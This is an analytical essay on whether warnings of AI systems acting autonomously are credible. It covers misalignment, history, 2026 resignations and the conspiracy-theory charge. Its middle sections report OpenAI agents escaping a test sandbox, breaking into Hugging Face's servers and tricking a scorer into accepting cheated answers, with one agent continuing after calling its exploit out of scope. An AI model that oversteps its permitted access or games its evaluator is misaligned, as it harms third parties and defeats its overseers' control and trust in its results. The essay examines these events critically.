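# Warnings that AI systems will act on their own: credible concern or alarmism?

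## What it means for an AI system to make its own decisions

Some people warn that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to act autonomously against the wishes of those who build and use them, and that people may then be unable to stop them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing. It became front-page news in 2026, after AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another firm's servers during a test, and after researchers resigned from leading AI companies with public warnings. Some people consider these warnings serious forecasts, while others consider them science fiction or marketing.

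People disagree about these warnings partly because they understand words like "decide" differently. Someone who reads that an AI system "decided" to attack a company may picture a faulty program or a creature with a will, and showing that a system is one or the other takes very different amounts of evidence.

### AI agents, training and misalignment

The systems at issue run on general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and do much else. Such a model is a large network of simple computing units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, describes the process. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions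 of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a person or an automatic check gives it a numerical score, called a "reward", and the algorithm uses that score to adjust the weights so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model drafts a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and continues based on it, often writing out its intermediate reasoning (a "chain of thought"). The user's instruction doesn't specify most of these steps. This saves the user work, but it also means an agent can take an unauthorised action, a step that its operator neither asked for nor allowed.

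Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can produce it. In the first, the score used in training is a poor stand-in for what people want. In one experiment, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A related failure is reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended task.

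The other route is subtler because it can occur even when the score is sensible. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that place" had earned identical scores during training, so training did not favour the goal the researchers intended. Neither failure requires ill will, and the coin agent's failure did not require much intelligence.

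### Four grades of deciding

The meaning of an AI system "deciding for itself" depends on whether people have left it to choose the steps, the limits on those steps, or the goal. Most cases fall into one of four levels of autonomy.

1. The system follows a fixed rule. Someone settled in advance what it does in each situation.
2. The system chooses the means to an assigned goal, from among moves that people permit.
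3. The system takes unauthorised steps towards an assigned goal.
4. The system pursues a goal that nobody assigned.

A thermostat follows a fixed rule, and anyone who knows the rule knows everything the device will do. Saying that it "wants" the room at twenty degrees adds no information.

A chess program chooses how to pursue a goal that its programmers set. They also specify the legal moves, but the program picks the move in each position, and a strong program will beat them. Its play can surprise everyone watching even though it never does anything except play chess, so surprising behaviour is weak evidence that a system has aims of its own.

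The third case is the break-in of July 2026. OpenAI had given its agents hacking puzzles in a closed test environment, but they got out to the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", though the agents' purpose was still closely related to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a long effort to trick the test's scorer into accepting answers that the agents had reached by cheating. A simple misreading of the limits does not explain every agent's conduct, since Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes a log in which one agent described the exploit as "outside intended scope"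 and then recommended carrying on.

To illustrate the fourth grade, suppose a firm assigns an AI system to keep its accounts, and over some months the system diverts money to rent computers and runs copies of itself on them. That alone would not settle the matter, because the system might be securing extra computers to keep better books. But if the diversion continues after the firm cancels the bookkeeping task or replaces it with another, something other than the assigned goal must explain the behaviour.

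The border between the last two grades is not sharp. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* places the break-in firmly in the third grade because the agents served an assigned goal. It argues that real agency would mean originating one's own goals, and that the test is whether an agent can refuse a task. A few agents did decline to take part, but the same models joined in on other runs, which the essay attributes to statistical variation. This reading is reasonable, but the coin agent doesn't fit it well. That agent did not originate a goal in any grand sense, yet training had left it with one that nobody assigned. One could describe the break-in the same way, if the assignment was to solve the puzzles and the agents in effect worked to satisfy the scorer. A system can therefore reach the fourth grade, at least on a small scale, without anything resembling a rebellion.

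### Can a program without a mind decide anything?

Many people object to saying that AI systems make decisions. The Irish technology site TechCentral.ie argues that "AI cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind." It adds that AI cannot reason and has neither a memory nor a mental model of the world.

The best-known argument that computer programs lack understanding is the philosopher John Searle's, from 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering notes in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers may be flawless, yet the person understands none of them, and on Searle's view a computer running a program is in the same position. If deciding requires understanding, no program decides anything, and it is false that an AI may decide to harm us, just as it is false that a river may decide to flood.

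A system can do harm without understanding anything, as a river does when it floods. Searle argues only that a program lacks understanding, however intelligently it behaves, so his argument does not help predict what it will do. Researchers can, however, check the claims that AI systems lack memory and world models. Developers routinely give agents memory as a tool. On world models, *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found internal representations of space and time in language models that held up when the wording changed. These representations fall well short of a human picture of the world, but they are evidence against the claim that such models have no world model at all.

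The usual reply to the objection is that "decide" can be meant functionally, as a description of a pattern in a system's behaviour. This reply draws on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then expects it to do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. People who play against a chess program do this without noticing. They assume that the program "sees" the threat to its queen and "wants" to keep her, so it will probably move her. Nobody could make that forecast in time by tracing currents through the chips. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly calls systems agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and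 goals.

A critic can object that "as if" is a convenient fiction and that underneath there is only mechanism. List replies that people are also only mechanism underneath. A voter is made of cells and electrochemical signals, yet explaining a vote still means citing what the voter believed and preferred, and a true description at the lower level does not make the higher-level one false. For Dennett, anything the intentional stance usefully predicts is by definition an intentional system, which seems to make agency depend on the observer. List instead treats successful prediction as evidence of a real capacity, much as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

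He also offers a causal criterion. A mental state, or its analogue in a machine, makes the difference to an action if the action would not occur without it and would occur with it in other similar circumstances. Researchers could apply this to an AI agent by removing its goal of passing the test and seeing whether the break-ins stop. They could then restore the goal, vary the surroundings and see whether the break-ins return. If both happen, "it broke in so as to pass" is a finding about cause and effect, and it doesn't depend on whether machines have minds.

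Another objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that produces statistically fitting text without stable beliefs. Such models do give inconsistent answers to different prompts. But List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that a system trained only to predict well may still acquire belief-like states, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. Whether a given model has such states is then largely an empirical question.

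The functional reply does not show that an AI system is conscious, feels anything or bears anyone malice. Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they state that their definitions assume nothing about consciousness. The reply also does not show which goal a system has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can more or less assume what a dog wants, and so infer what it believes from how it behaves near unattended food. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so the same behaviour fits several combinations of the two.

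Loose language makes it harder to say what it means for an AI system to make its own decisions. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objects to accounts in which OpenAI's agents "wanted" an answer key or formed a "conspiracy", because such words imply sentience without arguing for it and draw attention away from the company's own failures. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, her main target, replied that the behaviour is hard to understand without the language of intention. El Mostrador's *El peligro de la IA empieza en el lenguaje* (2026) describes the break-in in two ways. In one, the agents fear discovery and attack a third party to protect their secret. In the other, an optimisation process with an incorrect model of its evaluator spends resources to secure a condition it has already secured.

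The second version is better because it drops fear and guilt without weakening the explanation. It still describes the system as having a false belief, in the functional sense (an "incorrect model of its evaluator"), and a goal (a condition to secure). Both writers are right that intentional language can let companies off too lightly, but it doesn't have to. We can say that a dog chose to bite and still hold the person who left the gate open responsible.

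### Three claims that need separate evidence

The warning contains three claims, which are usually presented together. The first is that AI systems take unauthorised actions. The second is that people could lose control, meaning they could no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against human wishes. The third is that this could end in human extinction. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans (surveys often include a permanent loss of human power), and p(doom) is slang for one person's estimate of the probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many versions of the second and third claims assume superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work.

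Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss of control from today's unintended behaviour. They say the severe scenarios require three things: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities. The Hugging Face break-in came later. OpenAI remained able to investigate its agents and change how it ran them, so control was not lost in the sense defined here. But according to Social Europe, people discovered the conduct only after more than two months, and largely by accident.

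Evidence that AI systems take unauthorised actions may add little to the estimated probability of extinction. The probability of extinction by this route is the product of three probabilities: that unauthorised actions occur, that they lead to loss of control if they do, and that loss of control, if it happens, leads to extinction. Suppose someone puts these at 90%, 20% and 10%, figures invented for illustration. The product is 1.8%. An incident that makes the first claim certain raises it only to 2%. If the incident also shows that agents can evade monitoring for weeks, and the 20% becomes 40%, the product rises to 4%. The effect of a piece of evidence depends on which of the three probabilities it changes, and by how much.

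Other routes to disaster don't require AI systems to act on their own. People could lose control gradually by handing over more and more decisions, even if every AI system did as its operator asked. People could also use AI to design a pathogen, and Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that many researchers see the danger in that sort of deliberate use. Proof that a model can help with a pathogen would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI systems act on their own. Likewise, a good argument that extinction is far-fetched does not weaken the evidence for the more modest claim that AI systems take unauthorised actions.

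### Scepticism and dismissal

Scepticism means doubting a claim for reasons that bear on whether it is true, whereas dismissal means setting it aside without weighing the evidence, because of the kind of claim it is or who makes it.

Social Europe's essay gives reasons for its scepticism. It accepts that the break-in happened but argues, from what the agents did, that it does not show AI systems with goals of their own. The coin agent gives some reason to dispute that argument. Despite its doubt about goals, the essay also calls such systems extremely dangerous instruments.

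Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, dismisses the doomsday arguments as unsound. Gulf News quotes him calling them "sci-fi" and saying that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help AI companies recruit. He has the expertise to form better reasons and may well have them, but the quoted remarks are about the kind of claim being made and the people it attracts, and they would apply equally well to a true warning and a false one. Believers can make the same mistake in reverse, for example by treating a researcher's resignation as proof that the researcher's fears are justified.

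Critics often combine a rival explanation with doubts about motives. TechCentral.ie argues that the break-in exposed dreadful computer security, an explanation anyone can test against the record. It also suggests that AI executives call for regulation because their companies are running out of options and rules would keep competitors out. That may be true, and it may be a reason to discount what the executives say, but it doesn't change the evidence in the agents' logs.

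## How the warning came to be seen as fringe, and how it gained standing

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The warning was respectable at first. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, gave an early version of it on a BBC radio discussion programme whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He expected thinking machines to overtake people quickly, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and he concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The heresy in the title was his questioning of the common view that nobody can make a machine think for them, not his prediction that machines would take control.

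Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for its operators to step in once they have started it. He argued that they should therefore be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. A mismatch between the two is close to what researchers now call misalignment.

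I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could also outdo them at designing machines, so each generation would build a better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, notes that the mathematician John von Neumann had already considered runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it.

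None of these men had a machine that could do what they warned about. They argued that if people build machines more capable than themselves, they may not be able to control them. Over the next fifty years the argument changed little, but researchers came to doubt that people would build such machines.

### Failed forecasts and bad company

AI researchers at first shared the premise that machines could reach human-level intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) writes that this goal drew most of them into the field for its first sixty years, but that they had come nowhere close to it. Some founders expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, according to a sceptical essay in Prospect (2026). A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, and IBM had built it only to play chess.

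After AI failed to produce the thinking machines it had promised, funders lost patience and researchers had little time for people who feared such machines. Britain cut its support for AI after a scathing report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and a second slump followed in the late 1980s, when the market for "expert systems" (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) collapsed. The AI researcher David Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that by 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most of his colleagues no longer asked what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on specific tasks such as autonomous driving.

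The warning also sounded like science fiction. Robots wipe out humanity in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, three decades before Turing's broadcast, and the *Terminator* films later made the idea widely familiar. This resemblance is weak evidence about whether the warning is right, because novelists described Moon landings, which later happened, as well as time travel, which has not.

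The warning's advocates also contributed to its fringe reputation. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer without a university post, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which soon dedicated itself to preventing an AI catastrophe. Much of the discussion took place on websites such as LessWrong rather than in journals. The "singularity" in the institute's name was associated with hopes of people merging with machines and escaping biological limits, which critics mocked as "the rapture of the geeks". Computer scientists who encountered the warning through these advocates often encountered it alongside those hopes.

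Raising the subject could therefore damage a career. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review that talking about artificial general intelligence in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Legg recalled that DeepMind's founders still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain, told the same magazine that he had thought the idea loony.

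Legg was describing the stigma of saying that AGI was possible, not of saying that it was dangerous. The warning shared that stigma because it assumed that AGI was possible. A student who needed a supervisor and then a job had good reason to pick another topic, so the arguments probably had fewer qualified people to defend them or properly refute them.

In the best-known put-down, from 2015, Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The implied argument is that nobody lives on Mars, so nobody knows what a crowded Mars would need, and there are problems on Earth to work on now. Because it gives a reason, this is scepticism rather than dismissal, although the reason concerns when to worry. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied with a different analogy, in which humanity is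 already working on a plan to move to Mars but has given no thought to what it will breathe there.

Ng and Russell disagree about how early work on AI safety needs to start. Ng is right to wait if human-level AI is a century away and making it safe takes ten years, but Russell is right if making it safe takes longer than building it. The record of failed forecasts supported Ng in 2015. It supports him less now that several of the richest companies in the world say they aim to build AGI and have systems that do much of what his generation thought was far off.

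### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called the way professions treat such ideas "boundary work". Philosophers had long asked what separates science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain from it. They gain intellectual authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they label pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

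Scientists draw the line between science and non-science differently depending on whom they are arguing against. In one of Gieryn's cases, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as practical and empirical when arguing against the claims of religion, and as pure and theoretical when arguing against those of engineers. Both descriptions were defensible, and Tyndall chose the one that placed his opponent outside science.

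This pattern is easy to recognise in AI. After the slumps, researchers had to persuade funders that their discipline was serious, and avoiding talk of thinking machines helped. Calling the warning science fiction or mere philosophy put it outside the field, where nobody was obliged to answer it. The political motive fits too, since researchers who conceded that their work might endanger everyone would be inviting regulation.

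But people who do boundary work can still be right about what they exclude. Gieryn also describes how anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh fought to keep phrenology out of science. Phrenologists claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, and their claim was false. So showing that AI researchers had professional reasons for shunning the warning does not defend it.

Krueger makes a stronger charge, that AI researchers often do not know the arguments they are rejecting. He once assumed that his colleagues had good reasons for not worrying about extinction, but after ten years in the field he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. He is not a neutral witness, since he believes that AI is on course to kill everyone, but others could check his claim about ignorance by asking researchers to state the arguments.

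Critics still draw such boundaries, sometimes with good cause. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI as an existential risk, drawn from two academic databases. They found bold and often unsubstantiated claims, and a considerable share of the articles linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. Their criticism of those articles looks fair. But they excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. A system does not need to be conscious to pursue the wrong goal, so articles that assume it does represent the case for worry poorly.

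### Conferences, money and famous names

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher whose 2007 book put the term AGI into circulation, says the idea went from crackpot to commonplace partly because of an annual AGI conference he helped start in 2008. The organisers often timed it to coincide with mainstream academic meetings, and more students came each year. He gives more credit to DeepMind, which he thinks was the first mainstream company to talk about AGI.

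Yudkowsky reportedly introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who had been an early backer of Yudkowsky's institute and became one of DeepMind's first large investors. Thiel and Elon Musk later helped set up OpenAI. Some of the people most afraid of AGI thus helped finance the companies that set out to build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

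In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Goertzel told MIT Technology Review that Bostrom took Yudkowsky's concepts and "wrapped them up in a very acceptable way". Musk and Bill Gates read the book, and the physicist Stephen Hawking was also issuing warnings. Grba objects that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how such a program would come about. The objection is valid but limited, and it would have applied equally to Good in 1965. Bostrom made the argument more careful and had an Oxford post, but he had no new observations of AI systems to report.

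A meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015 drew AI researchers themselves into the discussion. The Future of Life Institute, then a new non-profit, invited researchers from universities and companies, and many of them signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Musk gave $10 million for such research. The letter predicted no catastrophe, so researchers risked little by signing it, and the grants let them work on AI safety within an ordinary academic career. By 2020 Legg was saying that AGI was "coming in from the cold".

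The events of 2023 had more to do with the technology. Researchers at Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Goertzel doubts that GPT-4 showed such sparks, but he says AGI began to seem more plausible then. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI and later won him a Nobel prize, left Google to speak more freely about the dangers.

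The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, then called on the world in a 22-word statement to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. That spring the White House press secretary had laughed when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament.

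The statement contains no argument, so its weight comes entirely from the people who signed it, and their reasons for signing varied. Hinton and Bengio are the more interesting signatories because both had played down the worry in the 2010s, when their own methods were beginning to succeed. The company heads who signed had long talked about AGI, and their firms stood to gain from being thought powerful.

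### The warnings of 2026

In 2026 the warning increasingly came from the companies' own employees, as in the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier". The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, drew far more attention. He announced it on 8 September in posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

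Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hinton told the BBC that the estimate was "not unreasonable".

Both men had added a qualification that was missing from much of the alarm. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, but was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Their claim is conditional, like Good's, but they expect the condition to be met within years.

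The essayist in Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher could set off a panic with claims that others had made for years. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, weighs such testimony better in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He argues that Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues think, but that other parts of his thread were speculation or lay outside his expertise. Marcus rejects the forecast of extinction by 2030. He also defends Coxon against people who had misstated how long he worked at Anthropic and, without real evidence, called him a Democratic operative.

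Coxon's account of what colleagues think has support. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. It is therefore fairly well established that the fear is common at Anthropic. Whether it is justified depends on the argument and on how AI systems behave. Three Anthropic employees who agree may well have formed their views in the same conversations, so their agreement is limited evidence that the fear is justified.

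Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed within days with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safety measures, and he asked for independent evaluators, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Altman agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Financial Express' *Scaring people is unnecessary*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Heads of leading AI companies were now publicly asking for a slower pace, sixteen years after the warning had met with eye-rolling. Amazon, however, said it saw no need to choose between progress and safety.

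Two days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called those who wanted a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also spoke of "a sick conspiracy" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*), though he insisted that he was not playing down the risk. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied that the industry needed no general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns.

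The firmest denial came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. He said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, and CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026) reports that he called the predictions irresponsible and not based on science. He had been milder a few weeks earlier, when he said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026).

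Huang's figure does not contradict Hubinger's, because someone could think extinction is practically impossible by 2030 and still give it more than a 10% chance by 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends. A literal probability of zero would also be strange, since by the rules of probability no later evidence could raise it. Huang presumably meant "negligible", and there are arguments for that. Saying that the predictions are not science is boundary work and does not supply those arguments.

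In October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that alarmism without solutions was not leadership. In the same interview, he announced that the United States would propose to China a warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). By then an official could criticize alarmism and still plan for AI emergencies without seeming inconsistent.

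The warnings grew sharper in November. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Late in the month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

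Some people still doubted the warning. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who say they have no expertise in AI but have spent years examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They advise readers to trace the actual pathway to disaster and check the assumptions behind any estimate of its probability, which people who believe the warning should also want.

### Prestige, money and truth

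The warning was respectable in 1951, disreputable in 2005 and respectable again by 2023. Its central conditional claim hardly changed in that time and was either true throughout or false throughout, so its reputation cannot have been a reliable guide to whether it was true. Some of the change in reputation did follow evidence about how soon the problem might arise. The warning lost standing after forecasts failed and gained it when GPT-4 appeared, and a sensible person would have revised their estimate of the timing in the same direction. Much of the remaining change in reputation had other causes.

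| Step | What raised the warning's standing | New evidence about AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, from 2008 | Timing alongside mainstream meetings | None |
| DeepMind, 2010 | A serious company with rich backers | None at first; impressive results later |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | An Oxford philosopher and famous readers | None, though a fuller argument |
| Puerto Rico meeting, 2015 | Established researchers and $10 million | None |
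| GPT-4, 2023 | What the model could do | Yes, about capability |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Eminent signatories | None beyond their judgement |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | What the agents did | Yes, about unauthorised actions |
| Coxon and Hubinger, 2026 | Jobs inside leading companies | Testimony about colleagues' beliefs |

A critic could fairly say that the table shows a fringe idea gaining acceptance through money. MIT Technology Review compares the rise of AGI to that of a conspiracy theory that gets lucky and reaches people in power. But money and famous names also help true ideas gain acceptance, and the two entries marked "yes" depend on neither. For example, someone who had never heard of Bostrom or Thiel could still read the logs of the break-in.

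Fame now distorts the debate in the warning's favour. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists believe industry insiders too readily, whether they predict wonders or doom, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She has a point about expertise, because a forecast of extinction depends partly on how governments, armies and electricity companies would respond to a model that misbehaved, and people who train models learn less about that than about the models themselves.

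A high share price does not settle the matter either, because it is compatible with almost any probability of extinction. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% above their offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) explains why buying them was sensible whatever the buyers believed. Shareholders profit if the fears are overblown, and if everyone dies, they are no worse off than if they had kept their money in the bank.

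## Whether the warning is a conspiracy theory

People who call the warning a conspiracy theory may mean that it blames a secret plot, or that its believers let no evidence count against it. The warning does not depend on a secret plot, but the second charge is harder to judge because some versions of the warning are difficult to refute.

### A neutral meaning and a pejorative one

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, neutrally defined a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event by the actions of a small group of people working in secret. Some such explanations are true. President Nixon's aides conspired to cover up the Watergate burglary, and in the Iran-Contra affair US officials secretly funded rebels in Nicaragua with money from arms sales to Iran.

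Keeley asked whether anyone could tell bad conspiracy theories from good ones by their form alone. He found that the bad ones tend to share five features. They contradict an official account, assume wicked intentions, connect events that seem unrelated, concern well-guarded secrets and rely on "errant data", meaning facts that the official account fails to explain or that contradict it. But Watergate and Iran-Contra have all five, so he concluded that form alone can't separate good theories from bad. One of his own examples supports this conclusion. He listed the theory that the US National Security Agency monitored and recorded all transatlantic communications alongside the theory that aliens mutilate cattle. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the agency and its British counterpart were intercepting such traffic on a vast scale.

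The pejorative meaning concerns how people hold a belief. In *Conspiracy Theories*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) start from a definition much like Keeley's, under which the account that al-Qaeda carried out the 11 September attacks is a true and justified conspiracy theory. They then limit themselves to theories that are false, harmful and unjustified, which they say have a "self-sealing quality". Believers can suspect anyone who tries to refute the theory of being an agent or a dupe of the plotters, so the refutation doesn't persuade them. The philosopher Quassim Cassam adds that believers take missing evidence as a sign of how well the plotters hid it. In *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, Coady (2018) accuses the pair of equivocating over the term, which lets people speak as if every conspiracy theory were objectionable.

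Philosophers dispute whether the label "conspiracy theory" alone counts against a claim. M R. X. Dentith and others argue that it does not, since people do conspire and theories about their conspiracies are sometimes well supported. A critic can reply that the label is a fair first warning because most theories that get it are false. But that poor record partly reflects how people use the label, since they tend to drop it once someone proves the theory, as they did with Watergate. Believers also sometimes respond to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that short conversations with an AI system that offered counter-evidence reduced people's belief in their chosen conspiracy theory by about a fifth.

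### Heaven's comparison

The fullest case for the likeness comes from a journalist who has covered AI for more than a decade. Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, is concerned with the belief that AGI is coming. He treats the hope that it will save everyone and the fear that it will kill everyone as versions of that one belief. His argument has roughly these premises:

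1. The idea of AGI is flexible enough to outlive failed predictions. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, and when a date passes, believers pick a later one.
2. Believers think they have seen a hidden truth.
3. They hope for salvation, because AGI will cure disease, end scarcity or solve the problems that people have failed to solve.
4. They divide people into insiders, who "feel" AGI coming, and outsiders, who don't get it.
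5. Powerful people profit from the belief.

Conspiracy theories have these features too, so Heaven concludes that AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory". He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, says that he does not mean to dismiss the field's real results, and notes that AGI's believers do not accuse a secret cabal of holding it back. Within a month, Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) reprinted an extract under a headline that, without these qualifications, called the fear "just another conspiracy theory".

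Most of the features cited to liken the warning to a conspiracy theory are weak evidence against it, because they are also common among true beliefs. In the 1880s, the germ theory of disease involved a hidden truth (organisms too small to see), a promise of deliverance from plague, a division between people who could use a microscope and everyone else, and disinfectant makers who profited. But it was not repeatedly adjusted to escape failed predictions, so the charge that the warning is adjusted in this way matters more than the rest of the list.

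### Plotters, insiders and salvation

The warning doesn't involve a conspiracy. Companies say publicly that they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, and people who fear the result say so in bestsellers and on television. Alexandr Wang of Meta issued his warning in a social media post, Common Dreams reports.

The warning also explains disaster differently than a conspiracy theory does. Karl Popper's classic complaint, which Sunstein and Vermeule take up, was that conspiracy theories ignore unintended consequences and assume that somebody wanted whatever happened. Misalignment is an unintended consequence. Keeley describes conspiracy theorists as some of the last believers in an ordered universe, where people control events, even if they are the wrong people. Those who warn about losing control of AI fear that no person will control events.

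Heaven's argument about insiders is stronger. He writes that researchers who take AGI for granted talk as if they know something he doesn't, yet none of them has been able to tell him what it is. His example is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. According to Heaven, its message is that you either see what is coming or you don't. The manifesto does have that tone, but much of it extrapolates from trends in computing power and algorithms, and any reader can dispute those extrapolations.

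Warnings from employees who have worked on unreleased models are harder to judge, because these employees know things that outsiders don't, as a drug company's staff do. Companies could let independent evaluators check the employees' claims. But if a warning rests only on "you would agree if you had seen what I have", outsiders can't check it and are right to give it limited weight.

The promise of salvation fits the enthusiasts better than it fits the warning. Hassabis has spoken of people travelling to the stars and colonising the galaxy, and Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that AGI becomes a kind of god that can relieve earthly suffering. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want an international ban.

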